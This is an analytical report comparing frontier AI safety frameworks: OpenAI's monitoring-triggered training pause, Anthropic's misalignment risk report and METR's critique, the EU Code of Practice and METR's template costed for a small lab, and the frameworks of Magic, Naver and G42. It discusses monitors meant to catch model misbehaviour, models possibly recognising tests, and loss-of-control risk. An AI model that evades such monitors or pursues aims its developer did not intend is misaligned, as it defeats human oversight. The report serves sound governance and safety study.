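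OpenAI could absorb the pause partly because it affected only internal work. ChatGPT and the service that other companies build on kept running, as 北京商报 noted, so most customers would have noticed nothing. A start-up that has promised investors one new model this year has no comparable business to rely on during a pause.

The pause also depended on people being available at short notice. In August OpenAI set a rule for the most serious alerts from its monitoring system. The system pages the safety, security and research teams, who should stop the work if they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that in the September incident, software detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. OpenAI, one of the best-equipped companies in the world, stopped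 the work only about two and a half hours after that. The 30-minute rule may not have applied, because the alert may have had a lower priority.

OpenAI has since tightened the isolation of its research systems, made jobs quicker to stop, and added formal reviews. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to the public. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. Before employees can use a model outside the research systems, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect when it doesn't. Before release, staff run more tests and review the alerts from internal use, and outsiders test the most capable models. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decision at each stage, though 日本時事新聞 does not describe this as compulsory.

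OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that aviation and nuclear power use. OpenAI calls this ideal an "aspirational north star", so an adopter that promised full safety cases today would be promising more than OpenAI can deliver.

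### A low risk that nobody can confirm

Anthropic has gone furthest in writing such arguments down. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section of more than 65 pages on misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argues there through eight main claims that the risk is low. Some concern the models, such as the claim that they are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Others concern the chance that Anthropic would catch the damage in time. The section also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

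METR reviewed that section in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. But METR attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or how it had trained them to behave. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

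METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report would have been too optimistic, which is a reason to be careful with every company's framework, including those of smaller companies that have never shown an outside reviewer anything confidential.

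The review partly reassures adopters. A company whose models are well behind Anthropic's can make the same argument from limited capability, with more room for error. But the argument weakens with each new model, and a company that relies on it needs tests good enough to show when it no longer holds.

### The promise Anthropic took back

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced the unilateral promise to pause with a conditional one and added an appendix on commitments related to competitors. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), now in force, keeps that appendix.

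Anthropic said it was drawing on more than two years of experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings. According to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, one lesson was that capability thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than the company had expected. Anthropic also decided to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, which earlier versions had mixed together.

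The ambiguity was real, since Anthropic could not tell whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway, which shows that a company can keep a strict rule when the tests are unclear. A pause is probably a harder promise to keep because a company that halts training while rivals continue could lose its place among the leaders, whereas Anthropic expected the classifiers to add only a moderate amount of computing. Ambiguous thresholds explain why a pause is hard to trigger fairly, but they do not by themselves explain why it should depend on competitors.

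The best argument for the conditional version is that a pause by one careful company may reduce the danger very little if less careful companies carry on. But every company can reason this way, and then none stops first. Critics had accused Anthropic of retreating even before this change. Around the time of the ASL-3 activation, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, pointed out that such plans were voluntary.

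Since April 2025, OpenAI has had its own clause about competitors, which lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards more protective. These conditions make the clause harder to abuse, though OpenAI decides whether they are met.

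Anthropic's new policy in February lowered some standards but added a public roadmap with graded goals, regular risk reports and rules for external review, including how to choose reviewers and what access they get. Zhu counted 61 separate commitments in version 3.0. A company that copied the current text instead of an older one would avoid the strict promise to pause, but it would have to publish long risk reports and have a reviewer able to criticise them.

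Since then Anthropic has held models back without having promised to. In August it argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that had led OpenAI to stop training (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). By 30 November it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Its chief executive wrote that month that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). The November pause is evidence of willingness, but it applies to releases, while the promise Anthropic gave up in February also covered training.

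### What an adopter would have to match

Some of these costs are lower for smaller companies. For example, OpenAI measures the 20% overhead for monitoring against the computing used to run the monitored models (inference), so a developer with a tenth of the activity would pay about a tenth as much, if it already had the software.

Security and staffing needs shrink much less with company size. Anthropic planned its defences around six main routes of attack, including employees' laptops, software suppliers and break-ins at its offices. A company of 100 people faces the same six, but 5.2% of its staff is five people. They would have to build and maintain something like Anthropic's 100 new controls. A rota for urgent alerts also has a minimum size. Keeping one person at a desk day and night takes more than four people working 40-hour weeks, and OpenAI pages three teams. A small company can put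 people on call at home instead, but they need the ability to judge the alert and the authority to stop the work.

Automation may reduce some of this burden. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that could find jailbreaks as effectively as the hundreds of outside researchers in its reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached this goal with an automated system in October, almost three months early. If others can buy or borrow such tools, a small team could test its safeguards much more thoroughly than it can now, but so far the example shows only what a well-staffed laboratory can build for itself.

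A written promise to stop may be the hardest part to match. In METR's comparison from late 2025, the frameworks of G42, Magic and NVIDIA all had conditions for halting development, and none of the three companies has revised its text since. Whether or not they took the idea from Anthropic, Anthropic has made its own promise to stop conditional. A company with few evaluators is unlikely to find the evidence that would trigger such a promise, and if it did, it would have to stop while its larger competitors had more freedom to continue.

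Such a company could reasonably loosen its text, as long as it does so openly. Developers often don't, and Zhu found that their own accounts failed to clearly identify 64% of material changes. Anthropic has published a marked-up comparison with every revision since version 2.2, so readers can see each deletion. This is probably the easiest part of Anthropic's framework maintenance to copy, since any word processor can produce the comparison in minutes.

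## METR's free template and the EU Code of Practice: what each clause costs a small lab

A small company that needs a framework can use METR's free *Example Safety and Security Framework* instead of copying one from Anthropic or OpenAI. METR has placed this complete draft in the public domain, so a company can publish it as its own without permission or credit. METR wrote it in the voice of an imaginary developer, with ready-made wording for most commitments and square brackets where a company has to supply its own details. METR released the first version on 7 April 2025 and the latest, version 1.2, in November 2025.

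Most of the template's wording comes from the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. METR added material from company frameworks and from California's SB 53, and colour-coded the text to show which passages a regulator asks for and which METR added.

METR writes on the template's cover, "We do not believe it is state-of-the-art", and it doesn't believe that the draft reduces risks to acceptable levels either. METR's *Published company policies*, an index of frameworks, calls the draft "illustrative only". The Code's first commitment is to adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework, so a company that published the template unchanged would be relying on a text that METR thinks falls short of that standard.

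### What the Code asks for

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives the full text of the chapter's ten commitments. A company that signs must identify the severe risks from its model, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable, and proceed only if they are. It must always examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. For each, it must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached, and estimate when a future model will reach it. It must also leave a safety margin, partly because tests can miss some of a model's ability.

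By the time of release, the company normally gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report that explains the decision to release the model and includes the test results. Afterwards it monitors the model and reports serious incidents, within two days if the model helped cause a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within fifteen if the model seriously harmed someone's health.

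The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, and the European Commission also says it is relevant only to a "small number of providers". They were probably not thinking of a lab of 150 people.

### Five clauses and the people they need

Under METR's template, a lab runs light, possibly automated tests each time a model's effective compute doubles. It runs them again after each round of post-training (the tuning that turns a raw model into a product), before it gives the model new tools, and before more teams get access. The lab needs an engineer to maintain the tests, some computing time, and someone who can interpret an odd result and has the authority to interrupt a training run. Without that authority, the tests only produce a record. The doubling rule is METR's example. The Code requires only "appropriate trigger points",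 which the company chooses and justifies, and it exempts these light tests from its standards for full evaluations.

A full assessment takes each risk the lab has identified from threat scenarios through testing to a decision. The lab must complete one before it puts a model on the market and before it releases a change that materially alters what the model can do. For its most capable model, it must repeat the assessment at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. Someone must be able to conclude that a risk is unacceptable and make the company wait. METR's template assigns oversight to a board-level committee or other independent body that meets at least quarterly. It assigns monitoring to an executive who does not run research or products, whom a lab of 150 people may well have to hire.

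Evaluators carrying out a full assessment must combine technical skill with knowledge of the danger they are assessing. A relevant doctorate, three years' work in the field, or having designed a widely used evaluation would count. They need a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible, enough computing for long and repeated runs, engineers to fix broken tests, and by default at least 20 working days. The four compulsory risks draw on different fields, and few virologists can also assess cyberattacks. If a lab has three evaluators, at least one has to cover two fields. Management also has to keep the 20 days from being cut as a launch date approaches.

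If a lab's model is at least as capable as every open-weight model, the template commits the lab to RAND's security level 3 (SL3), which should stop most malicious attackers. The Code describes the outside attacker that a lab must plan for instead of naming a RAND level. That attacker is a group roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major attack infrastructure already in place. To resist such a group, a lab needs a register of every device that holds model weights, encrypted storage, background checks on people with access, regular practice attacks, and a team that responds to alerts.

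METR gives no cost for SL3, but a lab of 150 people would need about eight security staff to match Anthropic's proportion. The person who runs security must also be able to refuse researchers convenient access to the weights.

The template requires SL4 for more dangerous models, including any that succeed half the time on machine-learning projects that take an expert 40 hours. METR notes in the same document that nobody has yet developed SL4 measures, so a lab that copied this clause in November 2025 would have promised protection that did not exist.

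Under the last of the five clauses, the lab gives outside evaluators free access, for each risk, to the model's most capable version, a version with the fewest safeguards, and the model's written reasoning. The lab may not retaliate over what they publish or, except in unusual cases, delay publication for more than 30 working days. It needs an engineer to set up secure access, a lawyer to write the terms, and a chief executive who will put up with public criticism. Finding evaluators may be harder. METR says it has piloted risk assessments with five companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and none of them is small. The Code lets a lab go ahead without outside evaluators if it starts looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 working days, finds nobody qualified, and allows for the extra uncertainty.

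### A lab with three evaluators

Consider an invented lab with 150 employees, three of them evaluators. Within a year, it moves from training with 10^24 operations to training with 10^26. That hundredfold rise is 6.6 doublings, so the lab passes six points at which the template requires a light check. The timing rules and the 20 days come from METR and the Code, but everything else in this list is an assumption:

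- Effective compute rises exactly in line with raw computing. Better algorithms would add further doublings.
- The lab goes through four rounds of post-training, which makes ten light checks in all. Each takes five person-days.
- The lab carries out two full assessments, one before release and one six months later, after it has changed the model.
- Each full assessment covers only the four compulsory risks, with two evaluators on each risk for 20 days. Testing safeguards, writing the Model Report and supporting outside evaluators take another 40 person-days.
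- The template also promises a report every three months on risks from the lab's internal use of its models. Each takes ten person-days.
- An evaluator works 220 days a year and spends a quarter of them on building tests, reading and meetings.

The three evaluators then have 495 person-days between them. The light checks take 50, the full assessments 400 and the quarterly reports 40. That totals 490, so on paper the lab has just enough staff time.

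The total depends most on the assumed number of evaluators per risk. That number is very uncertain because the 20 days are elapsed time, not staff time, and the Code specifies only "adequate staffing" during them. The table shows the total for one, two and three evaluators per risk, and for a lab that releases a substantial update every quarter.

| Evaluators on each risk | Person-days with two full assessments a year | Person-days with four full assessments a year |
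|---|---|---|
| One | 330 | 570 |
| Two | 490 | 890 |
| Three | 650 | 1,210 |

A lab with quarterly updates would exceed its 495 person-days even with one evaluator per risk. With two per risk, it would need five or six evaluators instead of three. These are high estimates, because the Code lets a lab reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still valid.

The doubling rule adds little work, although it looks like the most demanding of the five clauses. A lab that tested at every fourfold rise instead would skip three checks and save 15 person-days.

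The yearly totals also don't show how long an assessment can delay a release. With two evaluators per risk, a full assessment takes 200 person-days. If all three evaluators work on nothing else, that is 67 working days, or about three months in which the lab earns nothing from a finished model. The lab could start earlier, on an unfinished version, but it would then have to show that the results still hold for the final one.

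A model that turns out to be dangerous would take much more work. Under METR's template, a lab presumes that a model has reached the dangerous tier for biology if it does about as well on proxy tests as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, all released in 2025. A small lab can easily apply this rule, but before releasing such a model it must verify that testers can't find a universal jailbreak in "thousands of hours" of attacks. Two thousand hours is 250 eight-hour days, about half the working days the three evaluators have in a year. The lab could pay outsiders to do the testing, but it would still need people who can judge and fix what they find.

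### Clauses that lighten the load

The Code relaxes some requirements for small and medium-sized companies. Under the EU's usual definition, a company with fewer than 250 staff can qualify if its turnover is at most €50 million or its balance sheet is at most €43 million, so a lab with few sales might qualify however much it spends on computing. It could then send the AI Office a less detailed Model Report, put one board member in charge of oversight instead of a committee, and ask the AI Office for support with outside evaluation. These concessions reduce paperwork and simplify governance, but the lab must still run as many tests and plan for equally capable attackers.

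The clause on "similarly safe or safer" models can remove some of the testing by letting a lab compare its new model with a reference model, one risk at a time. The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter came out on 10 July 2025 or have passed the Code's full assessment. The lab must know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model qualifies if it raises no materially different threat scenario, scores no higher than the reference on good lightweight benchmarks (negligible differences aside), and has no other known feature that would make it materially more dangerous.

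For each risk on which the model qualifies, the lab needs no outside evaluators, and METR's template allows lighter tests. If the model qualifies on every risk, the lab can also skip the six-monthly updates.

The invented lab would struggle to use this clause for its main model. A model trained with a hundred times more computing than the lab's previous one would almost certainly score higher, so the previous one would be unlikely to qualify as the reference. A rival's closed model can't serve as the reference because the lab doesn't know enough about it. An open-weight model looks more promising, but the Code expects the lab to have all the information it would need to assess that model fully, and many developers who release weights keep their training data private. The clause is more useful for later products, because a lab that has fully assessed its best model could use it as the reference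 for a smaller, cheaper version.

The clause also favours labs that test badly, because poor elicitation lowers a model's scores and low scores help it qualify. The Code calls for a wide safety margin to cover measurement error, but a lab with weak evaluators may not know how wide to make it. If the reference model later loses its status, the lab has six months to find another or complete all the work it skipped, which could be difficult with three evaluators.

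The invented lab would save more time by not changing the model after release. If the model is still unchanged after six months, the lab doesn't need the second full assessment, and its total for the year falls from 490 person-days to 290. Few start-ups could go long without improving their main product, though.

The security exemption is much easier to claim. A lab can skip the Code's security commitment for any model less capable than at least one open-weight model, presumably because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one available for free. To show that it qualifies, the lab can download the stronger model and run the same tests on both with equal effort. One of its evaluators could do this in a few weeks.

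The Code doesn't explain how to rank models with different strengths, so a lab whose model is mediocre overall but unusually good at finding software flaws couldn't be sure whether it qualified for the exemption. The exemption also ends when the lab catches up with the best open-weight models, which its investors probably want it to do. METR's template requires SL3 security before development of a dangerous model begins, so a lab that waits until it loses the exemption to improve its security will miss that deadline.

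A lab can also avoid the security commitment by publishing its weights, because they then no longer need protection from theft. But it can't withdraw the model afterwards, and the template rules out open release for a model in the dangerous biology tier.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a lighter draft for developers well behind the leaders, begins with cheap benchmarks of general ability and of skills such as laboratory biology and cyberattacks. If a model stays below a set score on all of them and has no special training on chemical or biological data, the lab only has to publish the results and consult an outside auditor every few months. Once a model exceeds any limit, the lab must evaluate it thoroughly, then repeat the evaluation at every fourfold rise in effective compute and at least every six months.

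One evaluator could probably handle the benchmark stage alone, which makes this draft a much better fit for a small lab, but the limits are hard to set. METR leaves the scores blank but suggests staying below the best models of early 2024, which a competitive new model would now exceed. If the lab raised the limits to just below today's leading models, staying under them would no longer indicate safety. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its best model would give dangerous help with weapons, so a model can now be well behind the leaders and still need strong safeguards.

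### Has anyone copied the template?

There is no known case of a company basing its framework on METR's template. This is only weak evidence that no company has done so, because companies can use a public-domain text without acknowledging it. The nearest case is xAI, which has used wording similar to the Code's.

Some of the resemblance between the template and company frameworks may exist because METR borrowed from the companies. Magic's policy of July 2024 describes a model that "provides expert-level guidance" to a "non-expert malicious actor". METR's biology tier concerns "expert-level, interactive guidance" for "non-experts". METR quotes Magic's sentence in its comparison of frameworks, which it names as a source for the template. If either borrowed the wording from the other, it was therefore METR, though the words are ordinary enough that the similarity could be a coincidence.

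The Code also overlaps with what companies were already doing. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compared company practices with the Code's measures in the month the Code was published. One of the paper's eight authors is Campos of SaferAI, which helped with G42's framework, and METR's template draws on SaferAI's criteria for its governance section. The same few advisers have therefore contributed to several of these texts.

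Google DeepMind's framework and the Code both use the term "harmful manipulation" for a risk, but a shared two-word term is weak evidence of copying. If a new framework called for testing at every doubling of effective compute and set its cyber tiers at tasks that take an expert eight hours and 40 hours, it would almost certainly have come from METR's template, because the Code requires neither detail.

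## Magic, Naver and G42: early adopters outside the leading group

Magic, Naver and G42 published their frameworks between June 2024 and February 2025, when they could draw on the leading companies' policies, the Seoul commitments and outside advice. Magic wants to automate programming. Naver runs South Korea's largest search engine and trains Korean language models called HyperCLOVA X, while G42 sells computing and AI services. Naver and G42 signed the commitments at the Seoul summit. Magic was not among the sixteen original signatories, but it published a framework six weeks after the summit.

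### Magic's 50% rule

Magic published its AGI Readiness Policy in July 2024, before it had a model that could compete with the leaders'. The policy adopted the leaders' conditional rule and listed four dangers: cyberattacks, automated AI research, help with biological weapons, and autonomous replication and adaptation, which means a model copying itself to other computers and finding the resources to keep running. It described roughly what level of ability would require strong protection against each danger, but put off the detailed evaluations, which Magic promised to develop with expert help before deploying frontier coding models.

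Magic used LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems, to decide when those evaluations were due. According to the excerpts in METR's comparison, if a model scored above 50% at the end of a training run, Magic would add "a full system of dangerous capabilities evaluations" and planned safeguards to its policy before developing the model much further or releasing it. If the evaluations weren't ready by then, Magic would halt development until they were.

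In mid-2024, the best models scored roughly 50%. METR gives a score of 48.8% for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released that June. Magic was therefore promising to have its evaluations ready by the time it caught up with the leaders. This was a reasonable use of a small company's effort, because a model that writes poor code is unlikely to run a serious cyberattack, and an engineer can check a benchmark score in a day.

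Magic had very few people to do more than that. Eight weeks after publishing the policy, it reported in *100M Token Context Windows* (2024) that it had 23 employees, 8,000 NVIDIA H100 chips (about 350 per employee) and $515 million in funding. Magic was still looking for a head of security.

The policy made Magic's engineering team responsible for running the benchmarks, possibly with outside advisers, and for telling the company's leaders and board if a model passed the limit. Magic would also appoint someone to report to the board every quarter on the scores and on how far it had implemented the policy. The plan was realistic for the benchmark stage, although the engineers watching for a high score were also trying to achieve one. If a model had passed 50% that autumn, 23 people would have had to produce evaluations for four dangers or stop their main work.

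No model was close at the time. Magic admitted that its prototype was several orders of magnitude smaller than frontier models and not yet good enough at writing code. The company's first attempts to train larger models then failed repeatedly, as it recalled two years later in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026).

That post, from September 2026, describes a much stronger company. Magic reported that its new base model (the model before any tuning) predicted unseen text better than every available open-weight base model. On private code, it scored 0.194 bits per byte, a measure of prediction error, against 0.202 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The largest training run cost about $4 million.

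A bits-per-byte figure can't be converted into a LiveCodeBench score, and base models do badly on tests that require them to follow instructions. But a tuned version of Magic's base model would very probably score above 50%. DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model from January 2025, scored about 66% on a later set of LiveCodeBench problems, and Magic's base model beats a much newer one from DeepSeek.

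If a Magic model has passed 50% on LiveCodeBench, the promised evaluations should now be in the policy, but by Zhu's count Magic was still using its first version in September 2026. Magic may never have run the benchmark on these models, may have evaluations that it keeps private, or may have passed the limit and carried on. The public record doesn't show which. Magic's promise to halt matters more now than when it was made, because the company wrote in September that it would keep scaling up.

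Magic's stated goal is to build the best model for coding and "autonomous AI R&D", and its policy lists automated AI research as one of four dangers. The company is clearly able to test for that danger. It fitted scaling laws, which predict how performance improves with more computing power, to tests in 167 subject areas, and AI research was one of its priorities. Magic would still need outside experts to evaluate its models for biological weapons risks.

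The 50% limit is also dated. Under its policy, Magic can raise it if public evidence shows that models above it can spread freely without serious danger. The board must approve the change, with input from outside advisers on security and AI safety. Magic could now make a fair case for a higher limit, since anyone has been able to download models above 50% for almost two years, but the current limit applies until the company changes it.

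### Naver's sixfold rule

Naver's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) covered two kinds of risk. For one of them, misuse, such as help with biochemical weapons, Naver sorted AI systems into a four-cell grid by purpose and need for safeguards. A general-purpose system with little need for safeguards could be deployed with monitoring. For a special-purpose system with a high need for safeguards, the instruction was "Do not deploy AI systems".

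The other risk was loss of control, which Naver defined as AI systems severely disempowering humanity. To address it, Naver aimed to evaluate frontier systems every three months, and sooner if their performance had increased sixfold.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already used triggers of this kind, but Naver's are closest to those in Google DeepMind's first framework, which came out exactly a month before Naver's. Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Nobody else had used a factor of six, and the Seoul commitments didn't include one, so Naver very probably took it from Google DeepMind.

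The table compares the triggers that companies chose. Words in quotation marks come from the frameworks as METR reproduces them.

| Framework | Change that prompts new tests | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Fourfold rise in effective compute | Every three months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | ">2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough" | "as often as needed" |
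| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Sixfold rise in effective compute | Every three months of fine-tuning |
| Naver, June 2024 | "when performance is seen to have increased six times" | "quarterly" |
| Magic, July 2024 | More than 50% on LiveCodeBench | At the end of a training run |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | "4x or more in Effective Compute" | Every six months of fine-tuning |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Signs of "an exceptional increase in capabilities" | "regularly" |
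| G42, February 2025 | Cheap benchmarks that fail to rule out a danger | "throughout the model lifecycle" |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Signs of frontier capability in a first check | During and after pre-training, before release, and every six months |
| Amazon, February 2025 | A major update that could add to the model's abilities | During training and before release |
| xAI (draft), February 2025 | None | Before public release |

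A company that increased its effective compute a hundredfold would pass OpenAI's trigger six times, Anthropic's three times and Google DeepMind's twice. With a trigger as large as Google DeepMind's, Naver would have run most of its evaluations because of its three-month interval.

Naver changed Google DeepMind's sixfold rise in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as extra computing, to a sixfold rise in performance. Hardly any measure of a model improves that much. Between Magic's two largest runs, for example, ten times more computing reduced the error on private code by only 4%. The wording may be a translation error, because Naver added that the amount of computing could serve as an indicator of performance.

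But measuring compute alone would miss improvements in methods. Magic matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about a fiftieth of the compute, an advance that Naver's indicator would not have registered. Effective compute would capture such advances in principle, but a company needs good researchers to estimate it.

It is also unclear whether the timetable ever applied to Naver's own models. The framework divides AI into hyperscale, frontier and future systems, and sets an evaluation cycle only for frontier systems. In the same document, Naver calls its own model a "hyperscale sovereign language model". If Naver used "hyperscale" in the same sense both times, it had no frontier systems to which the promised quarterly evaluations would apply.

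If the timetable applied, about eight evaluations were due before Naver replaced the framework in July 2026. Neither version mentions any taking place. Naver also never defined what an evaluation had to include, so a single benchmark run might have been enough.

The safety work that Naver described in 2024 was mostly about harms other than loss of control. Its researchers built Korean datasets for testing how models handle sensitive questions and social bias, and applied them to HyperCLOVA X. In April 2024 the company held a public event where participants tried to provoke models into harmful answers in seven areas, including discrimination, disinformation and cyberattacks. This work was useful, and few foreign developers would have done it for Korean.

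### Retreat or adaptation?

Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0*, published on 7 July 2026, dropped the three-month interval, the sixfold trigger, the loss-of-control category and the cell that forbade deployment. Naver now classifies services instead of models, based on whether they operate in a field that South Korea's new AI law treats as high-impact, how widely people will use them, and how badly they could affect people's lives, money or fair treatment. The most serious combination requires an impact assessment before launch and further evaluations afterwards.

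Edaily, a Korean business newspaper, described this as a move from a single standard centred on performance to several criteria, including context. Naver gives a good reason for the move, which is that it is putting AI into search, shopping and other services and increasingly combines its own models with other companies' models. A quarterly check on HyperCLOVA X would miss a fault in a shopping assistant that runs partly on someone else's model. The harms Naver's customers are most likely to suffer, such as fraud or bad advice, also depend more on the service than on how powerful the model is.

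Naver has also added people. In March 2026 it set up an AI Safety Center, which advises the teams that build services and reports to the executive in charge of corporate responsibility. The 2024 framework already gave final decisions to the board or its risk committee, and had a working group to choose which issues reached them. Below that, it listed only a centre that brought teams together to discuss risks. Studies of other copied policies found that dedicated staff did more than the text to turn a policy into practice, so the AI Safety Center may well matter more than anything Naver deleted.

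But none of this explains the deletions. Naver still develops models, and it could test them as well as assess its services. If those models are far behind the frontier, continuing to check them against a stronger open-weight model would have taken little effort. Naver also writes that its services are starting to include agents that reason and act on their own within limits set by users. That makes loss of control more relevant to its business than it was in 2024.

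Naver removed the parts of its framework most likely to show whether it was keeping its commitments. An outsider could have asked for the latest quarterly result, or for an example of a system that Naver had refused to deploy. The new version requires safety measures "suited to the service context", which almost any measure could satisfy. Naver explains at length why it moved to services and says that it built on the earlier misuse risks, but it doesn't say what happened to the loss-of-control risk.

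Naver's additions can therefore fairly be described as adaptation, and its removals as retreat. The removals may not have reduced safety much so far, depending on how capable Naver's models are. Naver says it will share its work in publications such as an *AI Safety Progress Report*, which would be a good place to publish test results that settle the question.

### G42's tiers and its board

G42 had the most help, and it acknowledges on its website that it built its framework "in collaboration with SaferAI and METR". Some of the content reflects that help. In its draft for companies behind the frontier, METR suggests that a developer can sometimes show its model is safe by comparing its general abilities with those of a model that someone else has already evaluated. Under a similar rule in G42's framework, if its model scores lower on the relevant public benchmarks than an outside model that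 is definitely below a danger threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below the threshold too. METR's draft is undated, so it isn't clear which text came first, but METR worked on both.

The rule lets G42 rely on another company's expensive evaluations, which suits a developer with few evaluators. But it is becoming harder to apply because leading developers can no longer rule out dangerous biological ability in their best models, so G42 has to compare its models with older or weaker ones. Once its models outperform those, G42 must run in-depth evaluations, including fine-tuning and tests with tools. It may also test models in the language they were built for, such as Arabic or Hindi, which a developer that copied an American policy word for word would probably have missed.

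G42 set thresholds for two dangers, biological weapons and cyberattacks. A model reaches the biological threshold if it could enable someone with only introductory knowledge of biology to develop a weapon, or if it could help design a new weapon that is much more harmful. G42 lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation as possible additions.

G42's framework has four levels of safeguards against misuse and four for security. Level 1 requires nothing new and allows open release. Level 4 should withstand state-backed attackers. If G42 can't reach the misuse safeguard level a model needs, it must restrict deployment, and if it can't reach the required security level, it must pause further development of the model's capabilities.

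Even level 2, which G42 calls intermediate, is demanding. It requires that a determined attacker should not be able to reliably extract advice on weapons of mass destruction or automate powerful cyberattacks. Anthropic needed specialised classifiers, monitoring and hundreds of outside researchers to attempt something similar for biological weapons alone. Level 2 also covers fraud, misinformation and illicit images.

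So far G42 may not have needed anything above level 1. Its best-known models are the Jais family, which work in Arabic and English, and Nanda, which works in Hindi. None of these models has been among the most capable in the world. G42's subsidiary Inception developed Jais with an Abu Dhabi university and the American chip company Cerebras, and released the weights openly. It isn't clear which of its current models, if any, G42 treats as frontier models under its framework.

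A Frontier AI Governance Board oversees all this. G42's announcement names four members: chief responsible AI officer Andrew Jackson, who leads the board; head of responsible AI Adele O'Herlihy; head of technology risk Alexander Trafton; and general counsel Martin Edelman. The board reviews the most capable models, investigates reports that staff have broken the rules, and plans for incidents. None of the members' titles suggests responsibility for research or sales, which should make it easier for them to object to a launch. But all four work for G42, and the board refers serious breaches to the company's Executive Leadership Committee, which also approves any change to the framework.

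G42 also promised outside checks, but its framework and its announcement describe them differently. The framework provides for an annual external review of the framework's adequacy and how it compares with industry standards. According to the announcement, the annual reviews are meant "to ensure compliance". A reviewer could assess the framework by reading documents, but checking compliance would require access to staff, test results and records of the board's decisions.

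The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025) reported that G42 would begin with an internal risk analysis, with input from outside experts. G42 planned the rest in two phases, with six months to set up its governance and basic security and another six to expand its safeguards, monitoring and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. On that timetable, G42 should have finished both phases by February 2026 and had its first annual review and transparency report ready at about the same time.

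G42's summary page describes these plans but includes no evaluation results, board decisions or reviewers' names. It is unclear whether the company has released such material elsewhere, and therefore whether it has carried out the plans.

### Missing evidence and broken promises

None of the three companies is known to have broken its framework, but there is very little public evidence about whether they have kept to them. The table compares the companies on some of the signs that distinguish an empty copy from an immature one, and lists the evidence that would prove a breach.

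| | Magic | Naver | G42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit between text and company | Good in 2024, when the hard tests could wait | Doubtful in 2024, better in 2.0 | Good for the phased plan, doubtful for the higher safeguard levels |
| People responsible | Engineers, at a company of 23 in August 2024 | A dedicated safety centre since March 2026 | A board of four executives |
| Changes to the text | None by September 2026 | A new version in July 2026 | None by September 2026 |
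| Evidence that would prove a breach | A score above 50%, then more training without the promised evaluations | No sign, as this was only a goal | No external review or transparency report in the first year |

A missing document is evidence of non-compliance only if the company promised to publish it. G42 promised an annual transparency report, so if a thorough search found none, that would be evidence of non-compliance. The absence of published board minutes is not, because G42 never promised to publish them.

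In its old framework, from 2024, Naver described quarterly evaluation as a goal and did not promise to publish the results. Even if it had skipped every evaluation, it would have failed to pursue a goal rather than broken a commitment. The framework is therefore almost impossible to violate on this point, which is a weakness in the text whatever the company did.

Magic's compliance depends on whether one of its models has passed 50%, which probably only Magic knows. Until one does, the company owes no evaluations, so its silence is consistent with full compliance. After that, its public policy should include the evaluations, and their absence would be evidence of a breach. The September 2026 results make it likely that Magic has reached that point or soon will, but no recorded score confirms it.

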